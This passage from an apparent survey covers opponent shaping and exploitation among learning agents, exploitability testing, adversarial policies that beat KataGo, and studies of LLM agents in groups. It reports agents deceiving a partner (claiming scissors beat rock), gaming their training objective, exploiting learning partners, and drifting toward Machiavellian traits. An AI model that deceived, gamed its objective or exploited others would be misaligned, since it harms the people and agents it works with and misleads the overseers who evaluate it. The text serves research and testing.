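*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) explains that LOLA requires knowledge of how the opponent learns, looks only one step ahead, and relies on noisy second derivatives. Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), from 2022, avoids these limits by treating the opponent's whole course of learning as one long game and learning by trial and error what earns reward in it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that M-FOS agents rediscovered extortion strategies that theorists had identified only within the previous fifteen years. A later method, SHAPER, does the same as M-FOS with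 a single network that retains information from earlier episodes. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) targets opponents' beliefs instead of their parameters.

### Advantage Alignment for language models

The computation LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, adapted Advantage Alignment, a method that needs less computation. They first showed why language models might need it, using a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the partner gets 0. Whatever the partner does in that round, a player gains at least 1 by defecting. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore reinforces defection unless the partner already punishes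 it reliably, and a partner that is also learning has little reason to start. Under this training, models from several families cooperated some of the time at first, but all of them drifted to defection.

Reinforcement learning makes an action more likely in proportion to its *advantage*, the amount by which the resulting return exceeded a baseline. Writing $A^1_t$ and $A^2_t$ for the two agents' advantages in round $t$, Advantage Alignment replaces $A^1_t$ in the first agent's update with

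$$A^1_t+\beta\gamma\,A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k,$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor and $\beta$ sets the strength of the added term. The derivation assumes that the opponent favours actions with higher value, as in a quantal response equilibrium. If the first agent rewards the opponent after rounds that went well for the first agent, the opponent will value the actions that led to those rounds more highly.

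Suppose cooperating in the current round lowers the first agent's return by 1 and raises the partner's by 2. Ordinary training gives cooperation a weight of −1, which discourages it. The added term changes this weight according to how earlier rounds went for the first agent. With $\beta=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the settings for the prisoner's dilemma, an advantage of +1 in each of the previous three rounds raises the weight to +1.2, so training encourages cooperation. If those advantages were −1, the weight falls to −3.2, and training discourages cooperation more strongly than ordinary training does. With the added term, the agent therefore learns to return favours and punish bad treatment.

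Piche and colleagues used two further games. In Split No-Comm, two agents each propose how many hats, books and balls to keep, and both know what the items are worth to each of them. In Trust-and-Split, the agents divide ten coins. Each draws a hidden rock-paper-scissors hand, and a coin is worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. They exchange messages before making proposals. If both ask for all the coins, they split them evenly and average 27.5 each per round. If the agent with the losing hand always lets the other take all the coins, they average 50 each. The table shows average rewards per round, with the first-named agent's reward first.

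| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Cooperator and greedy agent | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy agent | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |

The cooperators in Trust-and-Split learned from the sum of both agents' rewards. They do very well together, but a greedy partner can easily exploit them. This is a serious objection to summed rewards when agents have different owners. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment lose little to greedy agents and still gain from cooperation, though they take more than an equal share from unconditional cooperators.

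Piche and colleagues also trained new agents against fixed opponents. The agent trained against the open model GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort learned to cheat, for example by claiming that scissors beat rock. The one trained against an Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate, which was the most profitable behaviour it found.

Training against a stored collection of the agent's earlier versions helped in Split No-Comm, where rewards fell to the greedy level without it. But with $\beta=0$, every run became greedy even with the collection. This fits Weis and colleagues' finding, since earlier versions of one agent are much less varied than randomly drawn strategies.

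Evidence for the method from outside this study is mixed. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, tried to reproduce the original small-network result for the prisoner's dilemma and failed in all six runs, though no code is available for the original. Several of the original method's developers worked on the language-model version, so its success is not an independent replication.

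Another difficulty in using the method with rewards learned from preferences is that training needs the other agent's advantages, although the finished policy does not. If those advantages come from a fitted reward on an unknown scale, doubling the scale has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. Piche and colleagues had to choose a different $\beta$ for each game, from 0.5 to 2, and all three games supplied exact rewards. The experiments therefore don't show how well the method works when the partner's reward model is wrong or badly scaled.

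### When shaping becomes exploitation

An agent that can teach its partner to cooperate can also teach it to accept a bad deal. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a small language model as a *shaper*. It played five episodes against a partner that learned after each one, while the shaper updated its own parameters only after all five, to maximise its total reward. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation pays 3 and a lone defector gets 4, the shaper ended with 3.96 per round and the partner with 0.10. Two ordinary learners playing each other got 1 each. The shaper first sharply reduced how often it cooperated, then held that rate steady to keep the partner cooperating, and finally almost stopped cooperating.

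The same method improved the outcome in a stag hunt. Without a shaper, nine runs in ten ended with both agents taking hares, and the average reward was 1.30 (in this version, each agent receives 1 when both take hares). With a shaper, both agents hunted the stag and received 3.96. The effect differs between the games because a selfish agent gains from its partner's success when it hunts the stag but not when it defects.

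Changing the shaper's reward can compensate for an unfavorable game. When Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's own reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, its partner learned to cooperate and earned 2.86. Giving the shaper the sum of both agents' rewards would have been worse for its owner, because in the resulting equilibrium the shaper cooperates while the partner defects.

Lee and colleagues found that one learning rule can produce both cooperation and exploitation. Their method, DUOS, trains against many opponents to discover an update rule that uses only the agent's own experience and payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, two DUOS agents ended up cooperating in 99.8% of rounds. Against an ordinary learner, the DUOS agent cooperated in 16.4% of rounds by the end, while its partner cooperated in 92.9%. When Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with the DUOS agent using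 its final policy from the start, the partner cooperated in 14.1%. The exploitation therefore came from how the policy changed over time, so inspecting the policy at one moment might not reveal it.

That partner would have earned 1 or 2 more by defecting in any round where it cooperated. An observer who assumed it was playing well would infer that it liked being exploited. It is therefore risky to infer a learner's preferences when another agent has been shaping what it learns, just as it is when an agent manipulates the people who give feedback.

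Exploitative shapers also do badly against each other. Lee and colleagues paired M-FOS with SHAPER in a version of chicken where each player scores 3 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. Both had learned to drive straight at partners who give way, and they averaged 0.06 and 0.26. Training a rule against agents built to exploit it can offer some protection. For DUOS, this cut the most an opponent could gain in matching pennies from 0.376 to 0.144, but made no clear difference to DUOS's score in the prisoner's dilemma.

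Developers can look for exploitation during training by tracking each agent's return separately, since the team's total return can hide it. An agent that shapes its partner's learning is exploiting that partner if its own return rises while the partner's falls below what the partner would get if neither cooperated.

### Signs of unstable training

Averages can also hide failed runs. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs ended in greedy play. If those two earned the greedy reward of 27.5, the other six averaged about 46, and the reported mean of 41.6 is not typical of either group. A large spread between runs that differ only in their random seed is a reason to look at each run separately.

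In the failed runs, the probabilities the model assigned to its outputs when generating them stopped matching those computed during training. The updates then moved the model in poor directions, its language drifted, and it increasingly ignored the required format. Retries slowed these runs, so falling training speed was a sign of the problem. Piche and colleagues also applied the same settings to another model, Olmo 3 7B. In all three runs, its outputs became sharply more random after about 400 steps and then malformed.

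Agents may also exploit the training objective. Piche and colleagues saw that when $\beta$ was too large, agents made their own advantages negative, because the product of two negative advantages raises the added term. Garcia Segura and colleagues found that some agents learned to give illegal answers, which made future rewards easier to predict and so reduced another part of the training loss. Lowering the weight of that part helped. Plotting each term of the objective separately, along with the share of invalid actions, can help reveal such behavior.

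An agent's return can swing because its partners are changing, even when nothing is wrong with the algorithm. To find the cause, engineers can freeze the partners for a while and let the agent keep learning. If its return settles, the earlier swings probably came from the partners. If it doesn't, the problem is more likely to be in the reward model or the optimiser. Engineers can then check whether the reward model still predicts labelers' choices when they compare examples of recent joint behaviour.

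## Testing agents against unfamiliar partners and opponents

A stable return at the end of training shows only how well agents do with the partners they trained with. After deployment, they may meet partners with other habits or opponents who look for weaknesses. Engineers can test how agents handle such changes before release by freezing the trained policies and varying the other players, their number and their incentives.

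### A test procedure

1. *Hold out partners.* Before training, engineers set aside partners that training will never use, such as agents of different skill, agents from other methods and, if possible, people. Afterwards they pair each trained agent with these partners and record every player's return separately.
2. *Pair agents from separate runs.* They repeat the whole training with different random seeds and let agents from different runs play together.
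3. *Train exploiters.* For each role in the game, they freeze all the other agents and train a new one to earn as much as it can.
4. *Vary the group and the incentives.* They repeat the tests with more agents, fewer agents and different payoffs.
5. *Estimate the Nash gap twice*, once with the learned rewards and once with the true ones.

Suppose two of four training runs in the stag hunt end with both hunters going for the stag, and the other two end with both taking hares. Hunters paired with their training partners earn 3.5 each on average. Hunters paired across runs average only about 2.2, because in two-thirds of those pairings one goes for the stag while the other takes a hare.

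Researchers know the true rewards in a simulated game, but elsewhere they have to rely on new comparisons, as in the earlier check in which labelers compare an exploiter's behaviour with the original. If labelers prefer the deviation 73% of the time, the estimated gain under the Bradley-Terry model is 1. But an exploiter trained on the learned reward looks only for deviations that increase that reward. If the learned reward for a lone defector is 3 when the true reward is 5, the exploiter never defects, so labelers never see a defection. Engineers therefore also need to record deviations that are unprofitable under the learned reward, either by scripting them or by training exploiters on several separately fitted reward models.

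### Why a trained exploiter gives only a lower bound

In small games a computer can find each agent's best response, and therefore the Nash gap, exactly. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) does this with linear programs and divides the gap by the number of players to get a measure called *exploitability*. (Other papers define the word slightly differently.) In large games, researchers train exploiters $\pi'_1,\dots,\pi'_K$ and take the best:

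$$\max_k V_i^{\pi'_k,\pi_{-i}}-V_i^{\pi}\;\le\;V_i^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}}-V_i^{\pi}.$$

The right side is agent $i$'s true gain from deviating. The left side can't exceed it, because the exploiters are only some of the possible policies. Any gain an exploiter achieves is therefore real, but finding no gain may just mean that the exploiters are weak.

In a 100-round game of matching pennies, an agent might play heads and tails at random until its opponent plays heads twenty times in a row, then always play heads. An opponent who knows this and wins when the coins match can play heads every round, breaking even on average for the first twenty rounds and winning the other eighty. An exploiter that explores at random produces that run in only about one game in 25,000, so it will probably report a gain of zero when the true gain is 80.

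Using several kinds of exploiter makes the bound tighter. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains two exploiters with different learning algorithms, adds a third that looks one step ahead, and reports the largest gain of the three. With few test games, the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, so it is safer to pick the best exploiter on one set of games and measure its gain on another.

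A falling estimate of exploitability may mean that the agent has become sounder, or that its remaining flaws have become harder for the same exploiter to find. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), for example, exploiters won about 1 per round against an early version of an agent for Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, and less against later versions. *NashPG* (2025) combines evidence from exact calculations for two small poker games, newly trained exploiters for larger games, and direct matches between methods.

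Even the exact gap doesn't measure how much harm an opponent can do if it is willing to lose reward itself. The gap at (Stag, Stag) is zero, yet a hunter who abandons the joint hunt gives up 1 and reduces the partner's payoff by 4. Where hostile opponents are likely, engineers should also train an adversary whose reward is the agent's loss. In a two-player zero-sum game, the two tests are the same.

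### Separating three kinds of failure

The table applies the two gaps to the games used so far.

| Failure | Example | Gap, learned rewards | Gap, true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Both hunt the stag; the model gives a lone defector 3, the truth is 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Equilibrium choice | Both take hares in the true stag hunt | 0 | 0 |
| Generalisation | The matching-pennies agent with the hidden flaw | 80 | 80 |

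If the gap is small under the learned rewards but large under the true rewards, this suggests that the reward model is at fault, and more training on the same reward won't help. The cause may be missing comparisons, tampered data, or a reward that was inferred from play and held only for the original players.

Neither gap shows whether the agents settled on a poor equilibrium. To find out, engineers have to compare the agents' returns with those at other equilibria. They also have to pair agents from separate runs to test whether their conventions are compatible.

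In a generalisation failure, the policy behaves badly in situations it rarely met in training, even though the reward is right. An exploiter can find such a failure if someone profits from it, but finding the others requires tests with held-out partners. For example, if a hunter gets lost whenever its partner arrives from the north, the partner gains nothing by arriving from there, so an exploiter is not rewarded for finding the failure.

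### Adversaries that beat superhuman Go programs

The best-known exploiter experiments targeted KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go. KataGo learned by self-play and plays far better than any person when it searches ahead. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches before each move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained adversaries against frozen, progressively stronger versions of KataGo. The adversaries could query KataGo's network on any position but could not access its weights.

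One adversary got the Go program KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against a version of KataGo with a hand-written rule against passing early.

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched version. It learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capture it. This *cyclic* attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched program at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo plays well beyond the level of the best humans. At ten million visits, when a move takes over an hour on good consumer hardware, the attack still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly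 before it lost the ring.

The adversary lost to amateur Go players, so its wins against KataGo came from exploiting a specific weakness in the program. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from the adversary's game records and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. People had used KataGo for years without reporting the flaw.

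### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from cyclic positions. The original adversary then almost stopped winning. After further training against the new version, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated nine times between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Newly trained adversaries beat all three defences.

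| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 | "Gift": KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on attack positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, separately trained | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
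| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The amount of search differs between rows, so the win rates can't be used to rank the defences. More search usually helped the defender. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won 4% at 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board* reports that the adversary that won 65% against the December 2023 network won 27% at 65,536 visits.

The nine-round defence shows why a test needs new attackers. With at least 16 visits, the final version of KataGo usually beat all nine adversaries it had trained against, so a developer who tested it only on those would have called it robust. Yet the separately trained adversary reached its 81% win rate with less than 5% of the defender's computing. The defences did make attacks harder, and Tseng and colleagues think that training against a much larger and more varied collection of attacks might work. They also suggest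 that self-play may cause the weakness, since an opponent with the same blind spots never exploits them.

### What later work found, and what carries over

Researchers have since found the same difference in other games between playing well and being hard to exploit. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), exploiters trained against frozen Street Fighter policies had more success against agents trained for single-player mode than against almost all those trained for two players, but the two-player methods still struggled to produce policies that resisted exploitation.

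*PokaiTrainer* (2026) shows that an agent's vulnerability to opponents also depends on how it picks its moves. Its agent for competitive Pokémon battles computes a mixture of moves close to equilibrium. An opponent who knew the mixture could gain only 0.0004 per decision on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the agent always chose its most probable move, as it did in its evaluation matches, the possible gain rose to 0.117. Engineers should therefore test the exact decision rule they plan to deploy. These figures rely on payoff tables from the agent's own search, so they resemble a gap measured under learned rewards. A version with a different search method broke even against fixed opponents, but an opponent that computed responses to its strategy could exploit it in actual games.

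Such results are unusually easy to interpret in Go. The rules determine who won, so nobody has to learn the reward, and all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game have the same value. KataGo's defeats therefore can't come from a wrong reward or a poor choice of equilibrium. They are generalisation failures, and they show that an agent can play very well on average and still have severe weaknesses. Learning the reward from preferences would not remove that risk.

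However, a learned reward makes the test harder to interpret. A Go adversary that captures the ring has won, but when an exploiter raises its score against a negotiating agent, it may have found either a real weakness or behaviour that the reward model overrates, and someone has to judge which. In general-sum games, the exploiter may also gain without hurting the other agent, so engineers need to look at both agents' returns. For example, new opponents trained against an Advantage Alignment agent found that cooperating gave them the highest return.

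### Partners who are people

The cooperative cooking game Overcooked became the standard test of how well agents play with human partners. In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues found that agents trained by self-play did much worse with people than with copies of themselves. Agents trained with a model that imitated recorded human play did better with people. In 2021, DJ Strouse and colleagues trained an agent without recordings of human play, by pairing it with a varied collection of self-play agents, including early, unskilled versions of each. With human partners, it outscored an agent trained with an imitation model, and people preferred to play with it.

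By 2025, researchers better understood why self-play agents failed. In *OvercookedV2*, Tobias Gessler and colleagues also trained agents on situations that an unfamiliar partner might create, without prescribing a convention. Separately trained agents then coordinated well in the original kitchens. Most of the earlier failures were therefore due to poor generalisation rather than clashing conventions. Their new version of the game adds hidden information, so partners must agree on what their actions mean.

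Training agents in varied kitchens can help as much as training them with varied partners. Also in 2025, Kunal Jha and colleagues trained agents by self-play across a vast number of automatically generated kitchens, and these agents worked better with people than the competing methods they tested. The coding agents' high returns in Overcooked V2, reported earlier, came from pairing programs with other programs, so they don't show how well a program would work with a person.

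All these agents were trained on the game's own score. If a system learned its reward from preferences, human partners should also rate the joint behaviour after playing. Even if the agent's return is high, the learned reward may omit something they care about, such as whether the agent kept getting in their way.

### Does preference training change how groups deliberate?

Companies usually train language models on preferences between single answers, but may then deploy them in groups. To find out how this training affects group behaviour, researchers have to vary it while holding everything else fixed. Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2025) came closest to doing this in *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*. They used six methods to train the same model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to prompt a group to reconsider its reasoning. Copies of GPT-4o-mini played the group members, who in one task had to choose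 which cards to turn over to test a logical rule.

Each condition had 50 dialogues of ten turns. In a second set of conditions, group members were prompted to acknowledge the agent's suggestions but not act on them. The table shows the share of fully correct solutions and a partial score, which gives a quarter of the marks for each kind of card handled correctly.

| Training method | Correct, ordinary group | Correct, resistant group | Partial score, ordinary | Partial score, resistant |
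|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating good suggestions | 35.5% | 28.3% | 80.6% | 70.2% |
| Imitating whole dialogues | 36.9% | 47.4% | 81.2% | 80.9% |
| PPO with a reward model | 40.9% | 38.2% | 76.7% | 76.3% |
| DPO | 41.8% | 42.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |
| IPO | 35.2% | 39.1% | 82.5% | 77.4% |
| FAAF | 48.5% | 52.6% | 85.1% | 84.4% |

PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. FAAF, Nath and colleagues' own method, trains on comparisons, as DPO and IPO do, but explicitly accounts for what the group disagrees about. Nath and colleagues argue that methods such as DPO and IPO lose their guarantees when other people reinterpret what the agent says. The results only partly support this. With a resistant group, DPO and IPO each lost about four or five points on the partial score, but neither produced fewer fully correct solutions.

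In a second task, groups worked out the weights of coloured blocks. Ordinary groups with the DPO agent agreed on slightly more statements than those with the FAAF agent (5.7 against 5.1), but on average 16.6% of the statements they agreed on were wrong, compared with 7.1% for the groups with FAAF. An evaluation that measured only agreement would have favoured DPO.

The comparison isolates the effect of the training method better than the effect of preference training itself, because the starting model had already gone through general instruction training and there are no results for it without the extra training. DPO beat imitation of good suggestions in all four columns, so the card task gives no sign that training on comparisons did harm. The margins are also less certain than they appear. If each dialogue counts as one observation, a success rate near 40% has a standard error of about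 7 percentage points, not the reported 1. A cleaner experiment would start from a model with no preference training, train copies on the same material with and without preference training, and put both in the same groups.

### Larger groups and different incentives

Other experiments use finished models, so they can reveal a problem in group behaviour but not whether preference training caused it. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games of 20 rounds. They prompted each model to be either selfish or public-spirited, and had it describe a strategy in words before turning it into code. This produced 9,216 programs, which could play in groups of up to 256.

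In one analysis, 512 simulated users tended to copy the model and attitude of users who earned more. The table shows the total reward after 2,000 rounds of copying, where 0% is the worst possible total and 100% the best.

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods: contributions grow and everyone shares them | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk: half the group must contribute to avert a disaster | 57% | 23% |
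| Shared resource: heavy use depletes the stock | 91% | 15% |

In the public goods game, increasing the group size also made selfishness more profitable. Each contribution of 1 doubles before the group divides it, so a contributor gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. To isolate the effect of size, an experimenter would have to raise the multiplier from 2 to 32 in the larger group.

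The collective risk game comes closer to a pure case of players settling on the worse equilibrium. With 64 players, one equilibrium has exactly 32 contributing, because any contributor who kept their contribution of 1 would lose the benefit of 2. Another has nobody contributing, which scores 24% on the same scale. The observed score of 23% is close to that, although the population still contained a mixture of strategies.

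Willis and colleagues used prompts to produce the selfish and public-spirited attitudes, and did not compare models before and after preference training. They also assumed the rule by which users copy each other. Tests without copying showed more directly that scale can be a problem. Groups of Gemini's public-spirited programs managed the shared resource well with four players, but achieved only about half the possible welfare with 64.

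### Traits that change during play

Models may also change while they interact. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) ran over 3,500 three-player games of the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt with four models. Players talked before each of five decisions. Before and after the game, the models answered yes-or-no questions about 12 traits, such as agreeableness and willingness to manipulate others.

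The table shows the change, in percentage points, for a player with a neutral but competitive prompt. In the mixed groups, one of the other two players was prompted to be benevolent and the second to win by any means, including deception.

| Model | Agreeableness, all neutral | Agreeableness, mixed group | Machiavellianism, all neutral | Machiavellianism, mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | −17 | −32 | +6 | +36 |
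| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −9 | −15 | +14 | +25 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +4 | +3 | −9 | −8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

Repeating the system prompt at every turn made the drift worse in Llama and DeepSeek. Adding statements describing traits the model had shown before the game removed most of the drift. With these statements, Llama's agreeableness fell by 6 points instead of 46, and its Machiavellianism rose by 4 instead of 45.

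The models differ in many ways besides their preference training, so the experiment can't show that this training caused the drift. The measure is also indirect, because a model may answer a questionnaire differently after reading a hostile conversation without acting differently in its next task. Researchers could check this by extending Chang and colleagues' test with a new game and new partners, then comparing the model's choices with those of a copy that hadn't played the earlier game.

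### Success that depends on a shortcut

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) studied 18 models in a game that penalizes agents for helping each other. Each of two agents must choose an option for its own case, but one option is unsafe and only the other agent can look up which. Looking it up carries a penalty of 0.10 and means giving up a separate task worth 0.35. The agent can then post a warning, and the team succeeds only if both final choices are right. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in every game, Claude Opus 4.8 in 77.8%, Muse Spark 1.1 in 22.2% and Fable 5 in none.

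A simpler test fixed the partner's behaviour and varied the incentives. With a lookup penalty of $k$, helping increases the agent's reward only if its share of the team reward exceeds $0.35+k$. GPT-5.6 Sol switched from refusing to helping within 0.013 of this threshold on average. Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of cases where helping would reduce its own reward, although it correctly identified which choice would give it more. Yet in the full game it looked up the unsafe option only 26.7% of the time, so a test of one decision can be a poor guide to behaviour in the whole task.

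Malenfant also used an automatic method to rewrite the models' prompts for a higher score. Muse's success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, while its lookup rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In this version of the game, the option with the highest visible value was always unsafe, and the new prompts instructed the model to avoid it. When the unsafe option no longer depended on visible value, Muse's success rate fell to 12.5%, compared with 89.1% under its original prompt. When the lowest-valued option was the unsafe one, it fell to zero, compared with 100% under the original prompt.

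This is a failure of generalisation, since the score correctly measured success in all three versions. Changing the rule while keeping the prompt fixed revealed the failure, which testing with the original rule could not have done. Some models also received further training, by imitation or with a programmed reward, but none of these comparisons isolated preference training. A second prompt-writing method used sets of games that looked identical but had different unsafe options, and credited a lookup only when it improved the result. Muse's prompts from that method succeeded in every game under all three rules.
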